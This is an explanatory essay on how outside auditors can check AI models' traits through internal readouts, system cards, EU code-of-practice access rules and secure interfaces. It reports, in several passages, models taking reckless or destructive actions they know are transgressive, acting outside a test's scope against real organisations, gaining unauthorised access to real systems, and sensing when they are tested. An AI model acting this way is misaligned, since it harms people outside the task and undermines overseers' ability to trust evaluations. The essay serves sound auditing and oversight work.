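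The compute required limits how widely an auditor can use the method. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Projecting onto a persona vector takes only one dot product per token.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but not to repeat the audit of Opus 4.6, because both halves of that model's NLA are copies of Claude.

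### Internal readouts in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 describes its interpretability methods as experiments in investigating the model's behaviour. These methods included SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, lists SAE features for the later Claude Mythos Preview with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

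Later cards use such methods to support conclusions about the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internal analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that they are transgressive.

Anthropic scored the internal evidence from its audits of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit conversation, and a judge rates the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link an internal state to something the model chose or did. For awareness of being tested, 43 percent of conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card includes little or nothing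 about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An outsider can't find out by steering the model away from suspecting a test, because steering requires access to its activations.

None of these results comes from projecting activations onto a direction for a lasting trait such as sycophancy. The closest is the comparison of Mythos 5's self-reports with emotion directions, which concerns passing states. Anthropic does report on character traits, for example that sycophancy and hallucination are markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders can test that claim by chatting with both models and grading the replies, but they can't test a claim about activations.

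Outsiders without access to a model can still review its documentation. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not the models themselves.

### What the rules require

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the code's text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output) and token scores. The same terms apply to independent evaluators from outside the company.

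Several conditions weaken this provision. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early but finds none who are qualified. It must also weigh the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had.

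The code is also about large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than character as such. Its examples of risky tendencies include hallucination, deception and discrimination, so an auditor could argue that a readout for one of these is relevant. The list doesn't include sycophancy, but it is open-ended.

The code doesn't specify when access to activations is appropriate. It accepts processes that are "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these to three levels of access. Chat access would count as best practice, which they think might be enough for a minor update. Partial access to a model's internals would count as the state of the art, and full access to activations, gradients and fine-tuning as more innovative. This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They also describe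 AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic in question. A persona-vector readout requires activations, so AEF-1 would seem to require access to them for that test, although the standard doesn't state this explicitly.

The European Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers don't give independent auditors a right of access.

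Government institutes can get more access to a model than ordinary customers without getting its activations. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside an independent report, examines what those runs reveal about the model. Removing safeguards lets testers see behaviour that customers normally don't, but the EU code lists this kind of access separately from access to activations.

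### Ways round the limit

An outside auditor could write a test and have the developer run it. The auditor would supply the prompts, the controls and the code for building the persona vector, and would receive the scores. This needs no new technology and keeps the weights inside the company. But the auditor has to trust that the developer used the released model, ran the whole test and reported all the results.

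Honest developers can make mistakes here too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later discovered, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

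The auditor can catch some errors by mixing in replies that people have already rated as frank or sycophantic, without telling the developer which is which. If the projections don't separate the two groups, something is wrong. A dishonest developer could still read the replies and invent plausible scores. The developer could also train a model to score low on a test the developer has seen, so the auditor should keep some prompts secret until the final run.

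A second option is a secure interface that runs the auditor's text through the model and returns only the projections of its activations onto a persona vector. Charnock and colleagues describe similar tools, which let evaluators use some internal methods without receiving the weights. The interface would also have to build the persona vector, because that requires averaging activations the auditor never sees.

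The developer would also need to limit the number of directions, because enough of them would reveal the whole activation. In a toy model with two numbers per token, if the projection onto (1, 0) is 3 and the projection onto (0, 1) is 1, the activation must be (3, 1). Projections onto 4,096 independent directions would likewise reveal every number in an activation of that length. Ten trait directions and 100 random ones for comparison would reveal far less and be enough for a basic audit. But the auditor could then measure only the listed traits, and couldn't use an SAE or an NLA to search for unexpected ones. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, the auditor would also need an interface that allows steering.

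With this arrangement, the auditor has to trust that the interface runs the right model and calculates correctly. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm both without exposing the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could hide the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's test from the developer. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Some enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

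The third option needs no cooperation, because the auditor studies an open model in place of the closed one. This is useful for developing a test but provides little evidence about the closed model's character. Even the two open models that Zeng and colleagues compared responded quite differently to steering on general traits. The auditor can also use the open model to read and score the closed model's replies, but the score describes only the text. Treating it as an internal readout would mean assuming that the two models work alike inside, which nobody can check without access to the closed model's internals.
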